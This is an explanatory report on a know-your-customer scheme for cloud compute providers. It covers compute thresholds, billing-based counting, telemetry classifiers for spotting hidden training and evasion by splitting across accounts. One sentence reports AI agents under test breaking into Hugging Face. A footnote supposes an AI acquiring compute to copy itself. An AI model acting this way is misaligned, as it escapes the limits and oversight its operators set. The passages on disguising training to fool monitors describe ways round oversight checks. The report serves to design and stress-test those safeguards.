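# Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme for compute providers and its detection assumptions

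## What Egan and Heim proposed

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute providers would require cloud companies to identify, and in some cases report, customers who rent enough computing power to train a highly capable AI model. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme to the US government in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

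"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over a body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers. Both run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A large training run needs thousands of them in a cluster, a set of chips networked fast enough to work on one job. Egan and Heim use "frontier model" to mean a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous capabilities, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. More training compute typically yields a more capable model, so they treat very heavy use of compute as a sign that someone may be building a frontier model.

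Most developers rent this hardware. The compute used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far faster than chips had become cheaper, and few companies could afford to build and run their own data centers. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), writes that OpenAI developed GPT-4, a leading model of that year, on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, which Microsoft had built near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. A company that gives others access to computing power is called a compute provider.

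### The gap in the export controls

The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, because the controls covered shipment of the hardware but not its remote use. US cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were before giving them access. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, still did not count cloud services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

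Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to do more than enforce export controls. A government that could see who was renting the most compute would get early warning of sudden advances in AI and know which developers to approach about safety. It could check whether the leading companies were keeping the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. If Congress or an agency later wrote binding safety rules, compute providers could check that customers complied before giving them access to chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Egan co-authored, argued more generally that AI regulation should give compute providers legal obligations.

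Egan and Heim's October 2023 proposal followed earlier ones, which they credit. Earlier that year, GovAI (2023) had recommended KYC processes for very large uses of compute in its response to a British review of computing policy. In a Microsoft report that May, Smith proposed that AI companies know their cloud, their customers and their content, and suggested that data center operators report compute use "consistent with large training runs" to a regulator. Smith (2023) repeated the call to a Senate subcommittee that September. Microsoft's proposal was part of a much stricter regime that included government licenses for powerful models and for the data centers that host them. Egan and Heim kept the customer checks and the reporting but left out the general licensing system.

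### The banking model

KYC comes from banking, where it is meant to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing. US law requires banks to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses and look more closely at the riskier ones. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, who under the Treasury's definition include anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the government.

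One of two warnings Egan and Heim drew from the history of these rules is that a duty to report achieves little until somebody enforces it. Regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks and was fined $500,000, a record according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. The tax authorities had received 68,218 reports of large cash transactions in January 1985, the month before the case broke. A year later they were receiving more than 270,000 a month, the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986) reported. The fine was very small relative to the unreported transactions, so the publicity and the criminal conviction probably did more than the fine to increase reporting.

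The other warning is that customers may split up their activity to stay under a reporting threshold. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and because the figure was well known, people with something to hide began to split their money into smaller amounts. The US Justice Department calls this structuring, which it describes as making a series of transactions below $10,000 instead of a single larger one to evade the reporting rule (DOJ, 2018). Egan and Heim write that the PATRIOT Act of 2001 made structuring a crime, but the offense is older. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, discusses how Congress amended it after the 1994 Supreme Court decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States*. The date doesn't change the lesson for the cloud, which is that a customer who knows the compute threshold can try to divide a large project into pieces that each stay under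 it.

Banking KYC is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected a compute scheme to cost far less, because only a handful of models in 2023 were large enough to bring their developers under it. They also thought the companies renting out hardware on that scale (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia) could easily afford to comply. They expected the number of customers above the threshold to grow as training runs got larger.

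### How the scheme would work

The government would set a compute threshold, the total number of computing operations a customer could use before having to pass the identity checks. The threshold would initially be about the number of operations that the leading models of 2023 had needed, and the government would revise it regularly. Providers would use their billing records to track each customer's total, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

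What the checks might consist of is the subject of a long list in the paper, which Egan and Heim offered as a starting point for consultation with the industry. Its main items are these:

| Duty of the provider | Content |
|---|---|
| Identify the company | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, founding documents; names of directors, senior managers and board members |
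| Identify the people | Name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key personnel and all beneficial owners |
| Verify the answers | Checks against government registries at home and abroad |
| Ask about purpose | A high-level account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it |
| Monitor use | Attention to purchases that outgrow the stated project, and to patterns of use that do not fit the stated purpose |
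| Share information | Exchanges with other providers to catch evasion, in a form that preserves privacy |
| Report | Notice to the government of any customer matching its "high-risk" profile |
| Apply the rules | Refusal of above-threshold compute where export rules forbid it; possibly, confirmation that the customer follows safe-development practices |
| Keep records | A record of each decision to provide or deny above-threshold compute |

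Collecting the identity details should be easy, because any company of this size has already given them to its bank. Egan and Heim give a further reason for collecting them in a footnote: an AI system might try to acquire compute, for instance to copy itself, and requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would hinder it.

The provider would have to use judgment in deciding whether a customer fits the "high-risk" profile. It could check some of the suggested factors against a list, such as the US sanctions list or the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department puts foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US goods. Other factors would require it to investigate whether owners or board members have significant ties to a "country of concern", whether managers are affiliated with research institutions there, whether internet addresses or large flows of data lead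 there, or whether the source of a customer's money is unclear. A request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models would also count, regardless of nationality, so an American start-up whose board raises no concerns could still be reported to the government. This factor follows from the scheme's second aim, which is to help the government watch for sudden advances, since a jump in scale could be relevant to that.

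Under the scheme, a provider would report a customer who matched the profile, but would not have to refuse service on that basis alone. Egan and Heim recommended a separate, narrow amendment to the export regulations that would forbid providers to supply above-threshold compute to organizations on the Entity List without a license. They expressly did not propose to extend the prohibition to other Chinese customers. A Chinese company absent from the list could therefore go on renting compute, and the US government would know who it was and roughly how much it was using. The government could tighten the rule later if it learned something alarming. It could also order a provider to pause or end service to any customer who violated the scheme.

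### Why they opposed a ban

Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and a July 2023 bill would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would be hard to enforce and that US cloud companies and chipmakers would lose customers, while China focused on its own industry or found access elsewhere.

Their main argument is based on a difference between selling a chip and renting it out. Once a chip is exported, the seller cannot recall it or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many individually harmless chips into a powerful cluster out of sight of the US government. A provider supplies rented compute from moment to moment and can limit it or switch it off. The provider also knows how much each customer is using, so a rule can single out the few very heavy users and leave the rest alone.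 *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a later comment to the government by Heim and Egan, makes the same case for rented compute, with KYC as the means of knowing the end user.

This argument is good for chips but weaker for models. Switching off a cluster stops a training run, but it does not take back a finished model. The customer can download the weights, and as Smith observed in the Microsoft report, moving weights across borders is trivial. The flexibility that Egan and Heim value is therefore most useful early in a training run, so it depends heavily on how soon the provider notices the run. A ban would face the same difficulty, because a provider that cannot identify its customers cannot exclude the Chinese ones. The paper treats visibility as a precondition of any policy here, including a ban.

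### Who would run it

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Department of Commerce to design the scheme with industry and to administer and enforce it, drawing on BIS and the Treasury's financial-crime office. They recommended an executive order as the legal basis. An order of January 2021 had already told Commerce to make cloud companies verify account holders' identities to counter cyberattacks. The two requirements could form tiers, with a light check for all customers and a thorough one for those above the threshold.

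With the Bank of Boston in mind, Egan and Heim asked for substantial penalties and suggested rewards for whistleblowers. They acknowledged a problem that these tools only partly address, which is that providers understand their own systems much better than a new government office would. The office might not notice when a provider failed to apply the checks, or might come to rely on the industry to judge what was feasible.

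Foreign governments would eventually have to join the scheme. US companies own most of the world's large data centers, so a purely American scheme would have wide reach at first, but customers who valued their privacy could move to countries with lighter rules. Egan and Heim advised starting with diplomacy in Europe, which has about a quarter of all data centers, and in Japan. They envisaged a later intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The US could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, though they thought shared purpose would work better.

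### What the scheme leaves out, and what it claims to detect

Some dangerous models need little compute, and the scheme would miss them. Egan and Heim mention specialized systems that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They accept this gap because a threshold low enough to catch every such model would give the government more reports than it could handle and burden the whole industry. The scheme also excludes inference, so it does not cover how people use a finished model, however large the deployment.

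The scheme's most awkward omission is companies that train on their own hardware. Google, for example, both rents out compute and develops frontier models, and when it trains a model in its own data centers, there is no customer to check. Egan and Heim suggested widening the definition of "compute provider" so that large technology companies would monitor and keep records of their internal use. They left the details to further research and noted that covering in-house compute would probably require a new executive order. Without that coverage, the domestic half of the scheme would miss some of the developers most important to monitor.

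For customers who rent compute, the scheme depends on what a provider can detect. Egan and Heim argue that a provider already has the information it needs, because it must know the type of chip and the number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour) to bill the customer, and the size and networking of the cluster to fill the order. It does not need to look at the customer's code or data. They are confident that a provider can tell how much compute a customer has used, and that it usually knows about very large orders in advance. They are more cautious about whether it can tell what the compute is used for, because training and inference can both use compute intensively and a provider has difficulty verifying what customers say they are doing. Chip-hours and cluster design "tend to differ" between the two, which Egan and Heim call a helpful starting point, and their appendix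 describes such measures as "preliminary indicators prompting further checks". They therefore claim that billing and provisioning records are enough to show a provider which customers to question, but the provider must still find out from those customers whether they are training a frontier model.

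## Setting the threshold and counting towards it

The first half of detection considers only quantity, comparing a customer's running total of compute with the threshold. Egan and Heim do not give a number for the starting threshold, but they point to two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute when it released the model, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform.

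Egan and Heim chose the threshold partly because any customer near it could afford the paperwork, given that GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. They say regular reviews could lower the threshold because better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute, or raise it because society may get better at managing the risks of a given model.

Egan and Heim leave open what the compute threshold should track. To find the few developers at the frontier, the government should raise it as the largest training runs grow. But finding everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability requires lowering it as algorithms improve. The scheme has both aims, and a single threshold can't serve both for long.

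### From chip-hours to operations

Providers bill by the chip-hour, and a chip-hour converts easily into operations:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. The provider knows the first two quantities from its bills, and the chip's manufacturer publishes the last.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard hardware for large training runs in 2023. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training, so the cluster can perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If operations are counted at peak speed, the account reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure that US rules later used, after about 58 days, or 28 million chip-hours. A threshold at GPT-4's estimated training compute would be five times lower, so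 the account would reach it in 12 days.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50 percent and 80 percent of the threshold. In this example the warnings come near days 29 and 47. If the customer has not completed the checks by day 58, the provider ends its access. The paper is not quite consistent about when the checks begin. The main text says customers should enter the process before they reach the threshold, but a sentence in the appendix starts the process only when they reach it, which would leave an honest customer no time to comply.

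The warnings work best for customers who approach the threshold slowly. A customer with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, so the 80 percent warning would leave the provider only a little over two days to verify directors and owners, who may be in several countries.

The paper also sets no period over which the total accumulates. Without one, a company that keeps 1,000 H100s busy would cross 10²⁶ after a little over three years without ever having run a large job. If the count restarted every 12 months, only customers with about 3,200 H100s or more could reach the threshold. A regulator would have to choose a period, and a customer who knew when it ended could spread a project across two periods.

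### What the over-count costs

Counting operations at the chips' peak speed overstates how many a customer has performed. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and a reasonable estimate is that they average 40 percent of peak speed. At that rate, a customer whose account shows 10²⁶ operations has performed 4 × 10²⁵. Developers also use rented chips for trial runs and refinements. Egan and Heim note that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training itself, so the final run in this example may have used only 1–2 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth to a fifth of the total calculated from the bill.

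Some customers will therefore have to hand over documents and answer questions even though they have trained nothing close to the threshold. They would include a research group that runs thousands of small experiments, a company that reserves chips and leaves them idle, and anyone who uses a large cluster for inference. The error could also affect reporting, because an unusually large request counts towards the "high-risk" profile. If a provider compares a billed total with a published estimate for one model's final run, it can overestimate the scale of an ordinary developer's training by a factor of five or ten.

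A regulator might accept all this because the errors are mostly overestimates. Chips cannot run faster than their peak speed, so a customer whose billed total is below the threshold cannot have exceeded it on that provider's chips and can be ruled out without further checks. An unnecessary check takes some company documents and staff time, whereas a missed training run defeats the purpose of the scheme. Heim and colleagues point out that providers have access to basic technical data about how customers use their hardware, and a provider could use this data to make the count more accurate. But it would then be looking further into customers' activity than billing requires, and customers near the threshold would have a reason to make their chips look idle.

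The ceiling holds only if the provider counts at the right speed. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A provider that can't look at the job doesn't know which format the customer is using. If it counts at the 16-bit speed, a customer who trains in 8-bit could in principle perform twice as many operations as the provider counts. If it counts at the 8-bit speed, the account in the example reaches 10²⁶ in 29 days instead of 58. The rule would have to specify a format or how many 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

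The safety margin is also smallest for the customers a government would most like to find. Someone who copies a known recipe needs few trial runs. If such a customer ran the chips at 50 percent of peak and used them only for the final run, that run could reach 5 × 10²⁵ operations before the account hit the threshold.

### Why providers should know in advance

A running total shows only what the customer has already used, so Egan and Heim rely on the order itself for earlier warning. AI chips are scarce, and a customer who needs thousands of them has to request them in advance. Developers also want the chips in one tightly connected cluster, which the provider has to arrange. A purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through sales staff, who may already look into the customer to make sure it can pay. The example is a purchase of this size, since its 28 million chip-hours would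 cost $56 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

For the largest customers this has held up well. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, with the capacity due online during 2026. Google knew from the deal that Anthropic was about to use a lot of compute, and the US government could learn the same from the announcement. The argument matters for customers nobody has heard of, and whether it holds for them depends on the supply of chips. If chips become plentiful, a customer could start with a modest cluster at short notice and extend it month by month. Providers would then have to rely on the warning levels, which is why the paper asks them to keep counting after the contract is signed.

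The appendix also predicts that customers will use either very little compute or far more than the threshold, with few in between. Most of the heavy users would cross the threshold "from the onset", and the light users would not come close. If that is right, the exact threshold hardly matters, and neither does overcounting compute by a factor of five or ten.

The upper group certainly exists. A million chips as fast as an H100 would reach 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours at peak speed. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest data center companies, with OpenAI tied to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. It is harder to see from outside how these developers use the compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate it,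 as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. A provider's total for such a customer combines all uses, so it puts the customer in the right group but shows very little about any one model.

The lower edge of the gap is the doubtful part. Egan and Heim inferred the gap from the cost of frontier training and the small number of companies doing it in 2023. If developers can now build highly capable models with much less compute, some of them will fall within the gap.

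### Whether quantity still marks the frontier

Evidence from one leading company suggests that developers can advance the frontier with models trained on fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In many cases it used considerably less. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN, who credits Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish with clarifying this.

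McCandlish said that a rule relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models and that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). As an example, McCandlish cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California's AI safety law did not cover the incident, which McCandlish attributed to the law's compute threshold.

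This is a bigger problem for a threshold on models than for the count Egan and Heim proposed. California's law is based on how much compute went into a model, while a cloud provider adds up everything on a customer's account, including failed experiments, idle time and the training of other models. Developing one model with a final run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations can push an account past 10²⁶, given the usual trial runs and 40 percent utilization. Anthropic trained several models in 2026, so its billed total would have been well above the threshold even if every model had stayed below it. The amount of compute still identifies the big developers, but it no longer shows which of their models are the capable ones, and it may not identify a small developer who builds only one.

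How long the margin lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by first putting models on a common scale. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and fitted this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because all the models share one scale, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

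On this scale, a developer could reach a given level of capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before. This estimate is higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The scale reduces each model's abilities to one number, which hides some differences. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

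At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. About a year of progress therefore offsets the over-count of five to ten times. After that, a developer could build the same model without triggering an alert, even with the usual number of trial runs.

backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, since compute that nobody monitors may soon be enough to build something dangerous. Nesov was less alarmed. What matters is how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and the strongest models may still need a lot. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable public line of models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods new in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of three. Repeating it would then still take 10²⁶. These are guesses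 from outside the company, but the reasoning is sound for the very top of the range. With sixfold gains every year, though, it keeps a fixed threshold useful for months rather than years.

AI companies have started to look for other measures of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they hold back at common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and described several drawbacks of using loss as a limit. For a cloud provider, a simpler drawback is that only the developer can see the loss.

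### What a lower threshold would catch

To address these problems, Egan and Heim proposed changing the threshold over time, and they named algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower it. The principle is right, but it would be hard for the regulator to apply. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the government would have to halve the threshold every four to five months to keep catching the same level of capability. A review that consults industry each time is unlikely to keep up.

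The regulator would also need to know how much compute developers are using, which AI companies usually keep secret. Outsiders' estimates can be far wrong. Nesov had assumed that some of Anthropic's 2026 models took about as much compute as 50,000 H100s could supply, but after the disclosure the new guess was 25,000. A KYC scheme would help a little, because the billing records of known developers would give the government at least an upper limit on their compute use.

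Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家. The effect of a lower number on cloud customers is easiest to see in terms of H100s, counted at peak speed:

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Smallest cluster that reaches it in a year | Time for 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 28 million | $56 million | 3,200 chips | 58 days |
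| 2 × 10²⁵ (about GPT-4) | 5.6 million | $11 million | 640 chips | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 320 chips | 6 days |
| 10²⁴ | 280,000 | $560,000 | 32 chips | 14 hours |

Providers do not publish how many customers they have at each size, so outsiders cannot use the table to work out how many customers each threshold would cover. Lower thresholds would clearly cover more of them, though. A cluster of 3,200 H100s is a major investment, while 320 H100s fill 40 standard servers, which a well-funded start-up or a university could rent for a year. A threshold of 10²⁴ would apply to anyone who kept four servers busy.

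There is also less reason to expect early warning. An order of $5.6 million may still go through a salesperson, but one of $560,000 spread over a year does not have to. The new customers would also come from the middle of the range, which Egan and Heim expected to be nearly empty. The over-count matters a great deal there, because many of these customers are so close to the threshold that idle chips or a few extra experiments could push them over it.

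Anthropic's recommendation avoids much of this by applying only to large AI developers. It would bring more models under the rules without adding many companies, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A KYC scheme can't be limited to large developers, because it is partly meant to find developers the government doesn't know about, and a front company or new start-up would look small on paper. A provider with a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to cover every customer above it and then work out which of them were training a model.

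## Telling training from other heavy use, and one customer from several

A large compute total does not tell a provider whether a customer trained a model or ran one. During training, the chips perform about six operations per weight for each token of text (a word or part of a word). Two of them produce the model's output and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Running the finished model takes only the two:

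training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

inference operations ≈ 2 × weights × tokens served

The scheme covers training but not inference, so a provider needs some way to tell them apart. Inference has used as much compute as training once a company has served three times as many tokens as it trained the model on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches that point in 30 days if customers run 1 trillion tokens a day through it.

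### What the order shows

Egan and Heim start with the type of cluster the customer requested, how its chips are networked and the number of chip-hours. In an ordinary large training run, all the chips must combine their results after each step, so they need one very fast network. For inference, a company can run many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips, and the groups need to exchange little data. An order for 20,000 chips in one tightly connected cluster therefore suggests training, while an order for the same number in small, separate groups suggests inference.

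These clues are better at ruling training out than at confirming it. A customer can't do a conventional frontier run on a few chips or over slow links, but a cluster built for training can also serve a finished model. Heim and colleagues point out that the same chips could do one big training run, several small ones or a mixture of training and inference. The order alone therefore doesn't establish how the customer uses the hardware.

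For the rest, the provider has to question the customer, and Egan and Heim admit that the answers are hard to verify. They mention methods that might let a customer prove how it used its compute without revealing anything else, but these were still research ideas, and nobody had yet explored a version for inference.

Looking inside a job would show whether it is training, but cloud contracts generally forbid this. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from reading the customer's code and data. This would block an inspection even if a regulator ordered one. The provider would still know the size of the order, because it has to assign the chips and bill for them.

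Confidential computing could eventually help the regulator too, because the same hardware might let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety test, while keeping everything else secret. But Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, was more pessimistic in its comments on a draft Commerce Department rule. It wrote that a compute threshold could cover too many customers because of providers' "lack of technical ability" to tell what heavy use is for, and that it would also miss small but powerful models. BSA still recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because it found the draft's own tests worse. Those tests would have required providers to judge whether a model had "technical parameters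 of concern" and whether it could help with social engineering or misinformation.

The industry thus supports the counting half of Egan and Heim's proposal but rejects the idea that providers can already identify training. BSA had an interest in rejecting it, since some of its members would have had to identify training themselves. But Egan and Heim admit nearly the same thing.

### What providers can measure

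In *Governing Through the Cloud*, published a month before BSA's comments, Heim and colleagues argued that providers could probably do better with data they already had or could easily collect. They sorted the data by how far into the customer's activity it reaches:

| Level | What the provider can record | Does it already do so? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Number and type of chips, networking, hours | Yes, to supply and bill the customer | Whether a training run of a given size was possible |
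| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many servers are working on one job, and in what pattern |
| Chip | How busy the processors and memory are | Some providers do | Steady activity, typical of training, or the more variable activity of inference |
| Workload | Code, training data, model design | No | Exactly what the customer is doing |

Heim and colleagues expected frontier training at 2024 scale to stand out in several ways at once. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips and keep them about equally busy for long periods. The servers would exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A popular chatbot, by contrast, has to communicate with its users, and its load varies with demand. Six cloud companies, large and small, told the researchers in interviews that providers often already collect data on chip use and network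 traffic to improve their services.

Chip-level data could also improve the count. Counters on the chip can show which number format a job uses, so the provider would not have to guess whether to count at the 8-bit or the 16-bit speed. However, providers rarely monitor individual customers that closely and would have to change their terms of service to do so. It would also be difficult to monitor "bare-metal" customers, who rent whole machines and run all the software themselves. For those customers, the provider may have only the order, the power use and the network traffic as evidence.

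Monitoring processor and memory activity is more intrusive than what Egan and Heim had in mind. They wrote that a provider would not need "any system level insights", though they did suggest network traffic as a subject for future research. The follow-up still avoids inspecting code and data, but it uses some system-level data to improve the chance of recognizing training.

The evidence in 2024 was limited. Researchers had trained software to sort AI jobs run on an MIT computing system into ten model types, with 95 percent accuracy. But in most such studies, the researchers had run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and commercial customers are much more varied. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, because a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They recommended combining automatic sorting with customers'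 declarations, and having staff investigate when the software's result was uncertain.

### A test with chip readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much a monitor can learn from the chips alone. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing the job: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. None of these reveals the customer's code, data or weights.

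The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, though the categories in their breakdown add up to only 149 workloads. The runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of them. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

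From each 30-second stretch of readings they calculated 166 features, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, a program in which several hundred decision trees vote on the answer, to say whether the chip was training a model. They tested it on runs it had not seen:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 98.2% |
| Training that it recognized | 98.9% |
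| Other work that it wrongly called training | 3.06% |

The pattern over time was essential. In a separate check on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured how many calculations the chip performed per unit of data moved. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A provider relying on this measure alone would mistake a lot of ordinary inference for training, which gives BSA's objection some support. Repeated readings largely solved the problem in the laboratory.

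A 3 percent false-positive rate would still leave a provider with false flags to investigate. If it checked 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training, it would correctly flag about 49 and wrongly flag about 29, so more than a third of its flags would be false. A real monitor would have weeks of readings rather than 30 seconds, so many chance errors would cancel out. But if a legitimate service looked like training, it would keep being flagged, and its operator would face the same questions every month. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a customer, but it would then miss more training.

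Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. It detected every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on new disguises, they left each family out of the training data in turn. Detection averaged 95.2 percent, excluding two families designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The rates for those two were 87 and 43 percent.

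The 43 percent is less alarming for this scheme because it comes from light fine-tuning, which changes a small part of a finished model and takes far less compute than building a frontier model. When the researchers disguised training that ran on several chips together, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Some robustness is to be expected, since training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference and the extra work uses energy. But the results with inside knowledge suggest that a provider would have to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

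The experiment and the scheme differ most in scale. Each of Rahman and Tajdari's runs used a single machine with at most eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. A frontier run uses thousands of chips in many machines. They expect the heavy communication in such a run to make it easier to recognize, which is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also tested only Nvidia chips, so the results don't cover the Google chips in Anthropic's 2025 deal.

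The researchers ran some inference workloads, but they list inference for many simultaneous users among those they did not test. Companies serve popular models this way, and it is the main legitimate activity that uses as much compute as frontier training, so it is the case that matters most to a provider. The 3.06 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often a provider would mistake a busy chatbot for a training run.

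Finally, the classifier depends on accurate readings. A cloud provider controls much of its own equipment, so a customer who rents chips would usually find it hard to falsify the readings. A company that trains on its own hardware could alter them, and a regulator would need tamper-resistant chips to prevent this. Chip readings therefore do little to help detect in-house training, which Egan and Heim's scheme already covered poorly.

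### One customer behind several names

Even a perfect classifier would miss a customer who split a large project among accounts or providers to keep each part below the threshold, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one organization poses as several customers. They think providers probably do this already, to stop people from getting around their terms of service. Heim and colleagues agree that a provider can fairly easily connect activity across its own data centers, but think this is harder when the project is split among different companies.

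Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide the connection. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule due to start in January 2024 would help by requiring companies registered in the US to disclose who controlled them. They still expected determined customers to conceal their identities, and suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks while there were few very large customers. Heim and colleagues add that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients, and that providers might need to do the same. They also warn that AI is making convincing false documents easier to produce.

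Providers would have to compare records to find a customer who is using several of them. US antitrust law may restrict this, since they are competitors and a list of who is buying how much compute would be commercially valuable. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on what the law allows, or that Congress pass a specific protection. They took some hope from a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But customer lists are more sensitive than warnings about hackers, so the statement offers only limited reassurance.

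Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would reduce the problem by letting two providers find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. But if a customer uses two shell companies with different names, the providers will find no match unless they have also identified the same person behind both, so information sharing depends on the quality of the ownership checks.

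Heim and colleagues made a more reassuring argument in 2024. A new generation of models usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the government set the threshold just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers. Few companies could supply enough chips, and organizing the work would be slow and conspicuous. This argument worked as long as better models required much more compute, but a developer who can train as efficiently as Anthropic has little reason to divide a run to keep it under 10²⁶ operations.

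### Combining the measurements

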